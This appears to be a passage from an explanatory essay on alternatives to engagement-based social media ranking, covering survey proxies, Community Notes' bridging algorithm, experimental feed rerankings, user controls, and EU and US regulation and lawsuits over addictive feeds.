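Operators can also rank posts by an estimate of something closer to the outcome they say they want. They usually keep the predicted clicks and replies and add further terms to the ranking score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,P(\text{action}_i) + w_s\,\hat{s} + w_q\,Q$$

Here ŝ estimates how this viewer would answer a survey question about the post, and Q is a quality score that is the same for every viewer. Other designs favor posts approved by people who usually disagree with each other, or have a language model judge what a post expresses. All of these are still proxies, and each can fail in a different way.

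### Asking people about single posts

In an *item-level survey*, the platform asks a user about one post, for example whether it was informative. It picks the users and posts at random, so the answers don't come mainly from the few people who like and comment most. The answers can also explain a reaction, such as whether someone liked a photo of a singer at an awards show because of the singer, the show or the dress.

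Platforms predict the survey answers they don't have, as YouTube does with its star ratings. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated with people's actual answers at around 0.2.

That correlation is weak. If predictions and answers were jointly normal, the post with the highest prediction out of 1,000 would get an answer only 0.65 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.24 if the platform knew every answer in advance. Some of the weakness is probably noise in the answers, since the same person might rate a post differently on another day. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model that works for cat videos may do badly on politics.

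Even so, a weak prediction can be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added a prediction of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

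### A question about coming back

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey measure that Meta designed to predict retention. After a video, viewers say how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding these answers to a model that predicted whether people would watch videos the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to a "worth your time" question or a question about the viewer's interests made no significant difference.

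To use the measure in ranking, a second model estimates p, the chance that a viewer would answer "likely" or "very likely". The system then adjusts the ordinary score:

$$\text{final score} = \begin{cases} \text{score} + \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ \text{score} - \beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \\ \text{score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta set the upper cut-off so that 80% of boosted posts would deserve the boost, and the lower cut-off so that 60% of demoted posts would deserve the demotion. About 40% of demotions are therefore mistakes, which may be why the penalty starts at zero and grows as p falls.

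In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026, almost as large as the gain. Likes rose by 0.17%, reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. The gain in sessions is tiny, though it would add 300,000 visits a day on a service with a billion daily visits.

People can return, or intend to, without being satisfied, so the fall in complaints is better evidence that users benefited. The ranking also uses a model's guesses in place of real answers, and the model bases those guesses partly on predicted engagement. The real answers were useful because they were independent of clicks and likes, and the guesses probably lose some of that independence.

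Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results are short-term and don't establish long-run value to users. Milli and colleagues object more generally that engagement figures alone can't validate a measure of value that is supposed to differ from engagement.

### Scores for quality

Platforms get quality scores from paid raters, from classifiers trained on human labels, or from fixed rules. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has scored websites by how much traffic they get from elsewhere and how central they are in the web's link network. A site that gets almost all its traffic from Facebook is more likely to be a clickbait operation.

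The case for including quality terms in the ranking is fairly strong, because Facebook users became less active without them in a two-year test. But rules based on a website's traffic measure the site's standing rather than the truth of each article, so an honest new publisher may score badly and an established one may score well on a story it gets wrong. Because the score is the same for every viewer, the platform also has to choose one definition of quality for everybody.

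Platforms can reduce that responsibility by looking at who approves of a post. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those with engagement from only one side, drawing less bullying and using more helpful and respectful language.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

*Bridging-based ranking* favours items approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, which began as Twitter's Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm selects which notes everyone sees. This algorithm does not order a feed, but the method could also be applied to likes. Meta modelled its notes programme on X's, according to *Community Notes* (2025).

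Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method. The model predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes μ as the general mood, meaning how readily people rate notes helpful overall, and $i_u$ as how friendly an individual rater is. The rater's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's is $f_n$, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness regardless of the rater's viewpoint. X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

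Nobody tells the model who is on the left or right. It works out viewpoints from the ratings alone, by choosing the values that minimise

$$\sum_{r_{un}} \left[(r_{un}-\hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)\right]$$

The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can. A note gets a high $i_n$ only if viewpoint can't account for its ratings.

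Suppose two notes each have ten ratings, eight of them "helpful". To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the general mood is fixed at 0.2, all raters are equally friendly, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Minimising the formula then gives these results.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the first camp | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the second camp | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
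| Note's viewpoint ($f_n$) | 0.51 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness ($i_n$) | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Result | Needs more ratings | Shown |

A simple vote would treat the notes alike. The model attributes most of Note A's support to the note's viewpoint, so more votes from the first camp would do little to help it.

X has since made the rule stricter for notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the current penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. Under that rule, Note B would score 0.32 and would need 18 ratings of the same quality before X showed it. About a third of the 529,847 unpublished notes in the paper's analysis were in Note B's position. The delay protects against luck and easily coordinated support, but a false post can spread widely while its note waits for more ratings.

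Twitter tested the method by showing people misleading tweets with or without notes. In the final survey, people who saw a note were 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, the effect was 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a simple supermajority. But Twitter used that survey to choose among algorithms, so the chosen algorithm's figure was probably somewhat inflated by chance. The final survey also included notes that would have scored too low for publication. In an A/B test on the live service, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the tweets.

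These effects are large for a short line of text. They show that the selected notes inform people, but not that approval from both camps guarantees accuracy. *Community Notes* cites research finding that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. It also says that bridging cannot correct for omissions, such as false claims that nobody writes a note about. Even if Note A were true, it would stay hidden as long as the second camp rejected it.

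The model also represents viewpoint as a single number, so it can capture only one line of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid fitting noise and expects to add more numbers as the data grow. Until then, a note could pass by uniting left and right even if it divides people along another line, such as religion or nationality.

### A language model looks for hostility

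Bridging needs many ratings, which a new post doesn't have. A language model can judge the post's text immediately against written criteria. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this approach on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without the company's involvement (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025).

A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server. The language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. At the start, such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

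The 1,256 participants took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added more of them. The experiments lasted ten days, but the feeds changed only on the last seven.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, next day (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
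| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change of about two degrees to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. That comparison makes a small shift sound large, and the margins of error run from nearly zero to more than four degrees. The opposite results of the two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone. They also help explain why the 2020 Facebook experiments found nothing, since those changed the order of posts or the politics of their sources rather than how much hostility people saw.

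The effects on emotions did not appear in the survey after the experiment, and nobody measured whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond a day. All participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and saw at least some politics there, so the effect on an average user would probably be smaller.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their figures don't fully support their conclusion that any effect would be small. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts and reposted 0.5%, compared with 5.0% and 0.7% in the control group. Differences of that size would matter a great deal to a platform, and the experiment was too small to tell whether they were real.

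### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, published in March 2026, is a much larger and longer test. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report that they invited other researchers to propose new rankings, had a panel of experts judge the entries, and tested three of them alongside two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The 9,386 people in the sample kept their usual ranking or got one of five others:

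- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if a classifier found qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. ("Bridging" here describes the tone of a text, not who approves of it.)
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same but also subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a liberal making a conservative argument.
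- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model thought both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

The two tone-based rankings can order the same posts differently. Suppose a well-argued but insulting post scores 0.6 for good qualities, 0.7 for manipulative ones and 0.6 for toxicity, while a bland post scores 0.3 for good qualities and 0 for the other two. Uprank Bridging puts the insulting post first. The other ranking subtracts half of each negative score, so the insulting post gets −0.05 and ranks below the bland post, which scores 0.3.

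In the table, an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. "Experience" combines answers to questions about whether people had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or seen things that upset them or that they considered bad for the world. A negative number means a worse experience.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
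|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

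The fall in polarisation is very small. It corresponds to the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowing by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, a change that on its own is just short of statistically significant. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. There was no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even in the group that got more news.

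The researchers had preregistered ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. But polarisation was the study's central question, and all five estimates are in the same direction. The result also fits Piccardi and colleagues' finding of a larger effect in a more political sample.

Participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X on their computers, so the extra 0.32 minutes is an increase of about 11%. This suggests that a healthier feed need not reduce use of a platform, but the evidence supports that only for reranking by tone, not for alternatives to engagement in general. The pooled estimates of time are almost exactly the same as those for the two tone-based rankings alone, probably because the analysis compares people who started on the same date, and the control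 group's date matches only those two rankings. The five separate estimates for X average about 0.13 minutes, and Diverse Approval reduced use of X by half a minute.

Diverse Approval is the ranking most similar in approach to Community Notes, and it had the smallest effect on polarisation. This result is inconclusive about bridging, because a language model predicted what each side would value and the researchers had not systematically checked its predictions. Still, the good results for notes have not yet been reproduced in feeds.

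### Dropouts, desktops and the case for adoption

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 55% kept it for the week needed to count in the sample, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The early dropouts can't have biased the comparison, because everyone kept their usual feed for at least two weeks after signing up. Later dropouts could have, but people left at similar rates in every group. The more serious problem is that the remaining participants may not be typical users. The researchers had to approach more than 250,000 people to find participants willing to keep a tracking extension for months for a few dollars.

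The extension also worked only on computers. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but their phones kept showing the usual feeds. Stray and colleagues argue that a platform could achieve more by changing its own ranking, because the change could reach phones too. They also argue that less polarised users would share less polarising material with their friends, and that creators, including journalists and politicians, would have a reason to write more constructively.

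The point about phones is surely right, but even if it doubled the effect, polarisation would fall by only about 0.05 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Any large gain would have to come from friends and creators, whose influence no experiment on individual feeds can test. Stray and colleagues also point out that a ranking change can apply to everyone indefinitely. Other attempts to reduce partisan hostility have moved feelings by 5.4 points on average, but most were single sessions whose effects may not last.

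### When creators learn the new rules

Creators in these experiments were still writing for the old ranking. If a platform adopted a new one, creators would soon design posts for it, as in the clickbait game. How well the new ranking worked would then depend partly on whether faking the rewarded quality takes less effort than achieving it.

Creators could often game classifiers of tone. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward "nuance", and in tests their classifier ranked a nuanced comment above one that wasn't 88% of the time. On real feeds it responded mostly to length, so they removed it. If a platform had launched it, creators could have gained reach by padding their posts. The extension also didn't move posts without text, so a creator could have avoided the penalty for insults by putting them in a picture. If a rule counts a post as hostile only when it expresses at least four of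 eight attitudes, creators can avoid that label by expressing three.

Predicted survey answers are harder for creators to optimize for because creators never see them, but the models that predict them rely partly on engagement and would reward some of the same tricks. Bridging is probably the hardest to fake. A like-minded group can't fake approval from the other side unless some members first build up a record of rating like their opponents. The easiest honest way to please both sides may be to say nothing that anyone could object to. Feeds would then become duller and might neglect disputes that people need to hear about. These are real drawbacks, but less serious than those of a feed full of outrage.

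### Who chooses the values

Piccardi and colleagues took their eight attitudes from earlier research that treats them as threats to democracy whichever party they come from. Most people would agree that support for violence is such a threat, but "opposition to bipartisanship" is more contestable because a person can have good reasons to reject a particular compromise. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they moved posts rather than removing them because of "censorship concerns", although moving a post far enough down has much the same effect for readers who never scroll to it.

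Bridging leaves more of the judgement to users. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that Community Notes gives discretion to users rather than the platform, and that anyone can reproduce its decisions from public code and data. But X still sets the threshold and decides whose ratings count. In the 2022 version, raters had to agree with the provisional verdict on at least 66% of the notes used to check them. This rule and a similar one for note writers removed about half of all raters.

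Even a widely shared goal such as reducing polarisation requires choices about what counts as improvement. The index in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* improves if people feel warmer towards the other party or cooler towards their own. About half the measured improvement came from participants feeling cooler towards their own party, which some people would not consider progress.

The drawbacks also differed between groups. Democrats reported most of the worsening in experience, while news knowledge fell by 0.15 SD among everyone else. With so many subgroup comparisons, either result could be due to chance. If they are real, a platform adopting these rankings would have to decide how much loss to one group is acceptable in exchange for a small overall fall in hostility.

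## User controls, regulation and lawsuits

Platforms can choose whether to adopt any of these rankings, but users, lawmakers and courts can put pressure on them. This pressure may change what the feed maximises, lead to better information about it, or make the existing target less profitable.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube lets people click "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on a suggested video, dislike a video, or delete one from their watch history. These controls add information about one user, which the system weighs against everything else that person has watched, but they don't change the objective the system optimizes.

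Two studies of the buttons reached very different results. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes an experiment with 22,722 volunteers, who shared data on almost 568 million recommended videos. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommended video. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer a version of the button that either triggered one of YouTube's own controls in the background or did nothing. It then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

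*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) used 140 automated accounts instead. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, until that topic made up between 20% and 37% of the top homepage recommendations. Each account then used one method 40 times in a row to try to remove those recommendations. The researchers surveyed 300 American adults about the buttons.

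| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in unwanted homepage videos (Liu and colleagues) | Adults who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% | 94% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |

The results for "Not interested" probably differ because Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as usual, and some may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected. The automated accounts rejected one topic over and over and watched nothing else in the meantime. The 88% is therefore closer to what a very persistent user could achieve, and the 11% to what an ordinary user gets. The 88% also comes from only five accounts per topic. Even after 40 attempts, no control significantly reduced unwanted suggestions beside a video that was playing.

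Selecting "Don't recommend channel" removed almost all of the rejected channels' videos from the homepage, but between 16% and 24% of the recommendations still came from other channels on the same topic.

Many people never find buttons such as "Not interested". Among those who knew about that button and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it, so poor visibility seems to be a bigger obstacle than unwillingness.

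### Topic sliders and feeds built by others

Mozilla also complained that people could use YouTube's controls only after a bad recommendation had appeared. Newer tools let users say in advance what they want to see. In 2025 TikTok rolled out sliders for seeing more or less of broad subjects such as sport or travel. That December, Instagram began showing American users an editable list of the topics it had inferred they liked in short videos. In February 2026 Threads, another Meta service, introduced "Dear Algo", which adjusts a user's feed for three days after they write a public post asking for more or less of something.

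These tools let users change the subject of the videos they are recommended, but not the objective the system uses to rank them. Someone who asks for more cooking will get the cooking videos the system ranks highest, and it may still rank them by how long people watch. Both YouTube studies predate these tools, so they can't show whether the tools work better than earlier controls.

The social network Bluesky goes further by letting users choose feeds that other people have built. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes two services for building them, Graze and SkyFeed. Letting other people build feeds can change the objective, since they may not care how long users spend on a feed. It also changes the incentives, because users who tire of a feed can drop it without leaving the network.

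Every optional tool is weak because most people keep the default. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares what Meta and TikTok tell European regulators with internal documents from American lawsuits. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use break reminders if they had to switch them on.

### What EU law requires of a feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts duties on platforms. Most of the important duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, which supervises these services, designated TikTok as one in April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026).

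| Duty | Article | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking criteria, and make any choice of feed easy to reach | 27 | Information |
| Assess risks every year, including those the recommender creates | 34 | Information |
| Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks | 35 | Possibly the target |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | 37 | Information |
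| Offer at least one feed that does not use profiling | 38 | The data behind the ranking |

A feed without profiling can still reward engagement instead of showing posts in chronological order. A list of the most-watched videos in a country would qualify, because it uses no data about the individual viewer. TikTok's feed without profiling shows popular videos. This duty therefore limits the data a feed can use about a user, but the operator can still choose what the feed maximises.

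Platforms have also made it hard to use feeds that don't rely on profiling. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because people struggled to find these feeds on Facebook and Instagram and could not save their choice permanently. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to stop the apps from switching back to the profiled feed. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind. In March 2026, another group, EDRi, filed a complaint that YouTube makes its own option "counter-intuitive and difficult to access" (EDRi, 2026).

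### Where the Commission's cases stand

The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for poor transparency rather than ranking. The Commission cited misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Its cases on feed design are at an earlier stage, and all three findings in the table are preliminary.

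| Date in 2026 | Service | Alleged problem | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Infinite scroll that switches off over time, effective breaks, a different recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, a "less engagement-oriented" recommender |
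| 6 November | TikTok's "For You" feed | Repeated videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image | Recommendations based on what users say they want |

The European Commission's complaint against TikTok and Meta is partly that they ignored their own data. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment left out how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Meta and adds that a separate investigation into "rabbit holes" on Meta's platforms continues.

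The November case deals most directly with the target. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more TikTok recommends that kind. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials told reporters that they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and concluded that TikTok's system for varying the feed was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" option stopped working after a while.

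The Commission wants TikTok to rely on users' explicit wishes instead of signals such as viewing time. This would probably help people who dislike what the feed keeps showing them, but stated preferences have faults too. A lonely teenager might well ask for videos about loneliness, so the Commission would still need some limit on repetition to protect users who ask for more.

A related bill, the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. If legislators keep the word "solely", the rule may achieve little, because a platform could comply by giving a small weight to quality or survey answers while engagement still determined nearly all of the ranking.

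TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). It had already dismissed the February findings as "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). Some lawyers also have doubts. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the legal basis of the Meta case is contestable and that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

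The companies can now examine the Commission's files and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) puts TikTok's 2025 turnover at over €30 billion, which implies a maximum fine of about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker applies the 6% to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, and this would make the maximum about $11 billion.

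The effect of such a fine on incentives depends on the cost of compliance. If a less engaging feed reduced TikTok's revenue by 10%, the company would lose €3 billion a year on the lower estimate of turnover, more than the largest single fine. But the Commission can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply, so refusing would get more expensive over time.

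### Feed laws in the United States and Australia

California and New York both passed laws on "addictive feeds" in 2024. With some exceptions, the laws bar platforms from showing a minor a feed based on that minor's data unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law in court. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand while the case continued. New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules that month, and the state's law takes effect 180 days after the rules are final.

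These laws define an addictive feed by the data it uses rather than by what it maximises. A personalised feed would need a parent's consent whether it ranked posts by predicted clicks or by predicted survey answers. A feed of the posts with the most likes nationwide would probably not need consent, even though it selects posts entirely by engagement. The advantage is that a regulator can check which data a feed uses much more easily than whether its target is a good one.

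Australia's government is consulting on a draft Digital Duty of Care bill that covers adults too. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, writes that platforms would have to prompt users to turn ranking off, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes a ranked feed that users would have to turn on. Which default the bill sets could matter more than anything else in it, because few people change defaults.

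### Instagram's objection to chronological feeds

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists in September 2026 that engagement can fall by up to 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. He also said such feeds get "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers".

Independent evidence supports the direction of the first claim but not its size. In the 2020 election experiments, time spent on Instagram fell by only 10%. Likes and comments may fall more than time does, and the 50% figure may describe an extreme case. Constantin replies that lower engagement is hardly an argument against the bill, since its supporters want that result. That is a good answer on time spent, but it doesn't address satisfaction. If users are much less satisfied with a chronological feed, the feed fails by Meta's own standard.

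There is much less evidence on satisfaction. Instagram's scores are internal, so outsiders can't check them. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, people only slightly preferred the ranked tweets. In a later experiment, people who switched X's algorithm off reported no significant change in well-being. Neither study involved Instagram, where photos and short videos from strangers may matter more, but both make a steep general drop in satisfaction look unlikely.

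Mosseri's point about publishers has better support. On X, news organisations' posts were more than twice as common in the chronological feed as in the ranked one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also cites research that chronological feeds can encourage spam and expose people to more harmful content. A chronological feed also rewards businesses that post often, which Constantin blames Instagram for having done, because each new post goes to the top. Limiting how many posts one account can place in the feed would address much of this problem without predicting engagement.

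These figures all come from people who were assigned a feed or, in the Twitter audit, rated tweets outside their usual feed. If a law only required platforms to offer the choice, most people who switched would expect to like the result, and they could switch back. An average loss of satisfaction is therefore a stronger argument against making a chronological feed the default than against making it easy to choose.

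### The trials over harm to young users

Hundreds of American lawsuits accuse social media companies of harming minors. According to Chapman and Steinberg, a federal court in California is handling claims against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube from school districts, families and more than 40 state attorneys general. A California state court is handling a parallel group of cases. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs focus on the platforms' design. They say the companies deliberately encouraged compulsive use through infinite scroll, autoplay and recommenders that maximise engagement, and that this led to depression, eating disorders, lost sleep and self-harm.

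Snap and TikTok settled the first state case just before its trial in early 2026. A Los Angeles jury then found Meta and YouTube liable for a young user's addiction and awarded $6 million in damages, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Both companies have appealed. The Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal on 10 July.

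The jury considered several design features together and judged the harm to one person, so the verdict provides little evidence about ranking in particular and can't settle how social media affects teenagers in general. Its main effect is on incentives. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, or $6 million roughly every 16 minutes. But if 1,000 similar claims each succeeded for the same amount, the total would be $6 billion, which would make a safer design look inexpensive by comparison.

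Settlements can also require changes to a product. TikTok recently settled a case with Alabama, but Commission officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

The lawsuits have already produced a lot of information. Chapman and Steinberg found that the companies track how particular features affect minors in far more detail than their European risk assessments suggest. Internal studies indicate that Meta and TikTok each classed millions of American minors as showing "problematic" or "objectively harmful" use. Many of the safety tools, such as screen-time limits and parental controls, were used by fewer than 2% of minors.

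Court filings released in November 2025 also describe a Meta study from 2020 called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing it. The plaintiffs call this a cover-up, while Meta says the study's method was flawed. Academics had already found a small improvement in mood among people who left Facebook.

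TikTok's leaders initially decided that a new screen-time tool could reduce usage by no more than 5%. This is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than a weak tool would be, because TikTok set the limit before it knew how well the tools would work. However, the plaintiffs chose many of the documents that are now public, and they may have left out cases in which a company accepted a larger drop in usage.

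### When a safety measure becomes the target

A regulator that asks for proof of safety also needs a proxy for it, and a company can aim at the proxy instead of safety. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds this weakness in TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok rated the remaining risk from its feed and related features as "Medium", partly because it had removed many videos about self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its safeguard against repetition covers videos that its rules allow, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether someone is still getting one sad video after another. TikTok also measured how many people adopted its user tools, not what effect the tools had.

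A company can raise adoption of its user controls without helping users. Meta turns on some time-management tools by default for teenagers, which would produce a high adoption rate, but the Commission found that teenagers can easily dismiss these tools and that the tools do not meaningfully reduce use.

The clearest documented case, from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, is a prompt that appears after a teenager has spent 60 minutes on the app in a day. According to internal documents reported by NPR in October 2024, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok judged the prompt partly by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", a measure by which it could succeed even if every teenager ignored it. TikTok said the complaint relied on misleading quotations.

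Measuring repetition directly would be better, but a feed could still pass a published test while remaining repetitive. Suppose a rule allowed no more than two videos in a row about sadness. A feed that repeatedly showed two such videos and then one about football would pass, even though two-thirds of its videos would be about sadness.

The Commission keeps its testing methods secret to make the test harder to game, but this also makes it harder for companies to know how to comply and for outsiders to judge whether the test is fair. A regulator could publish the outcome it wants, such as fewer long runs of similar videos, and keep secret only the accounts and topics it will test. A company could then prepare for the test only by improving the feed more generally.
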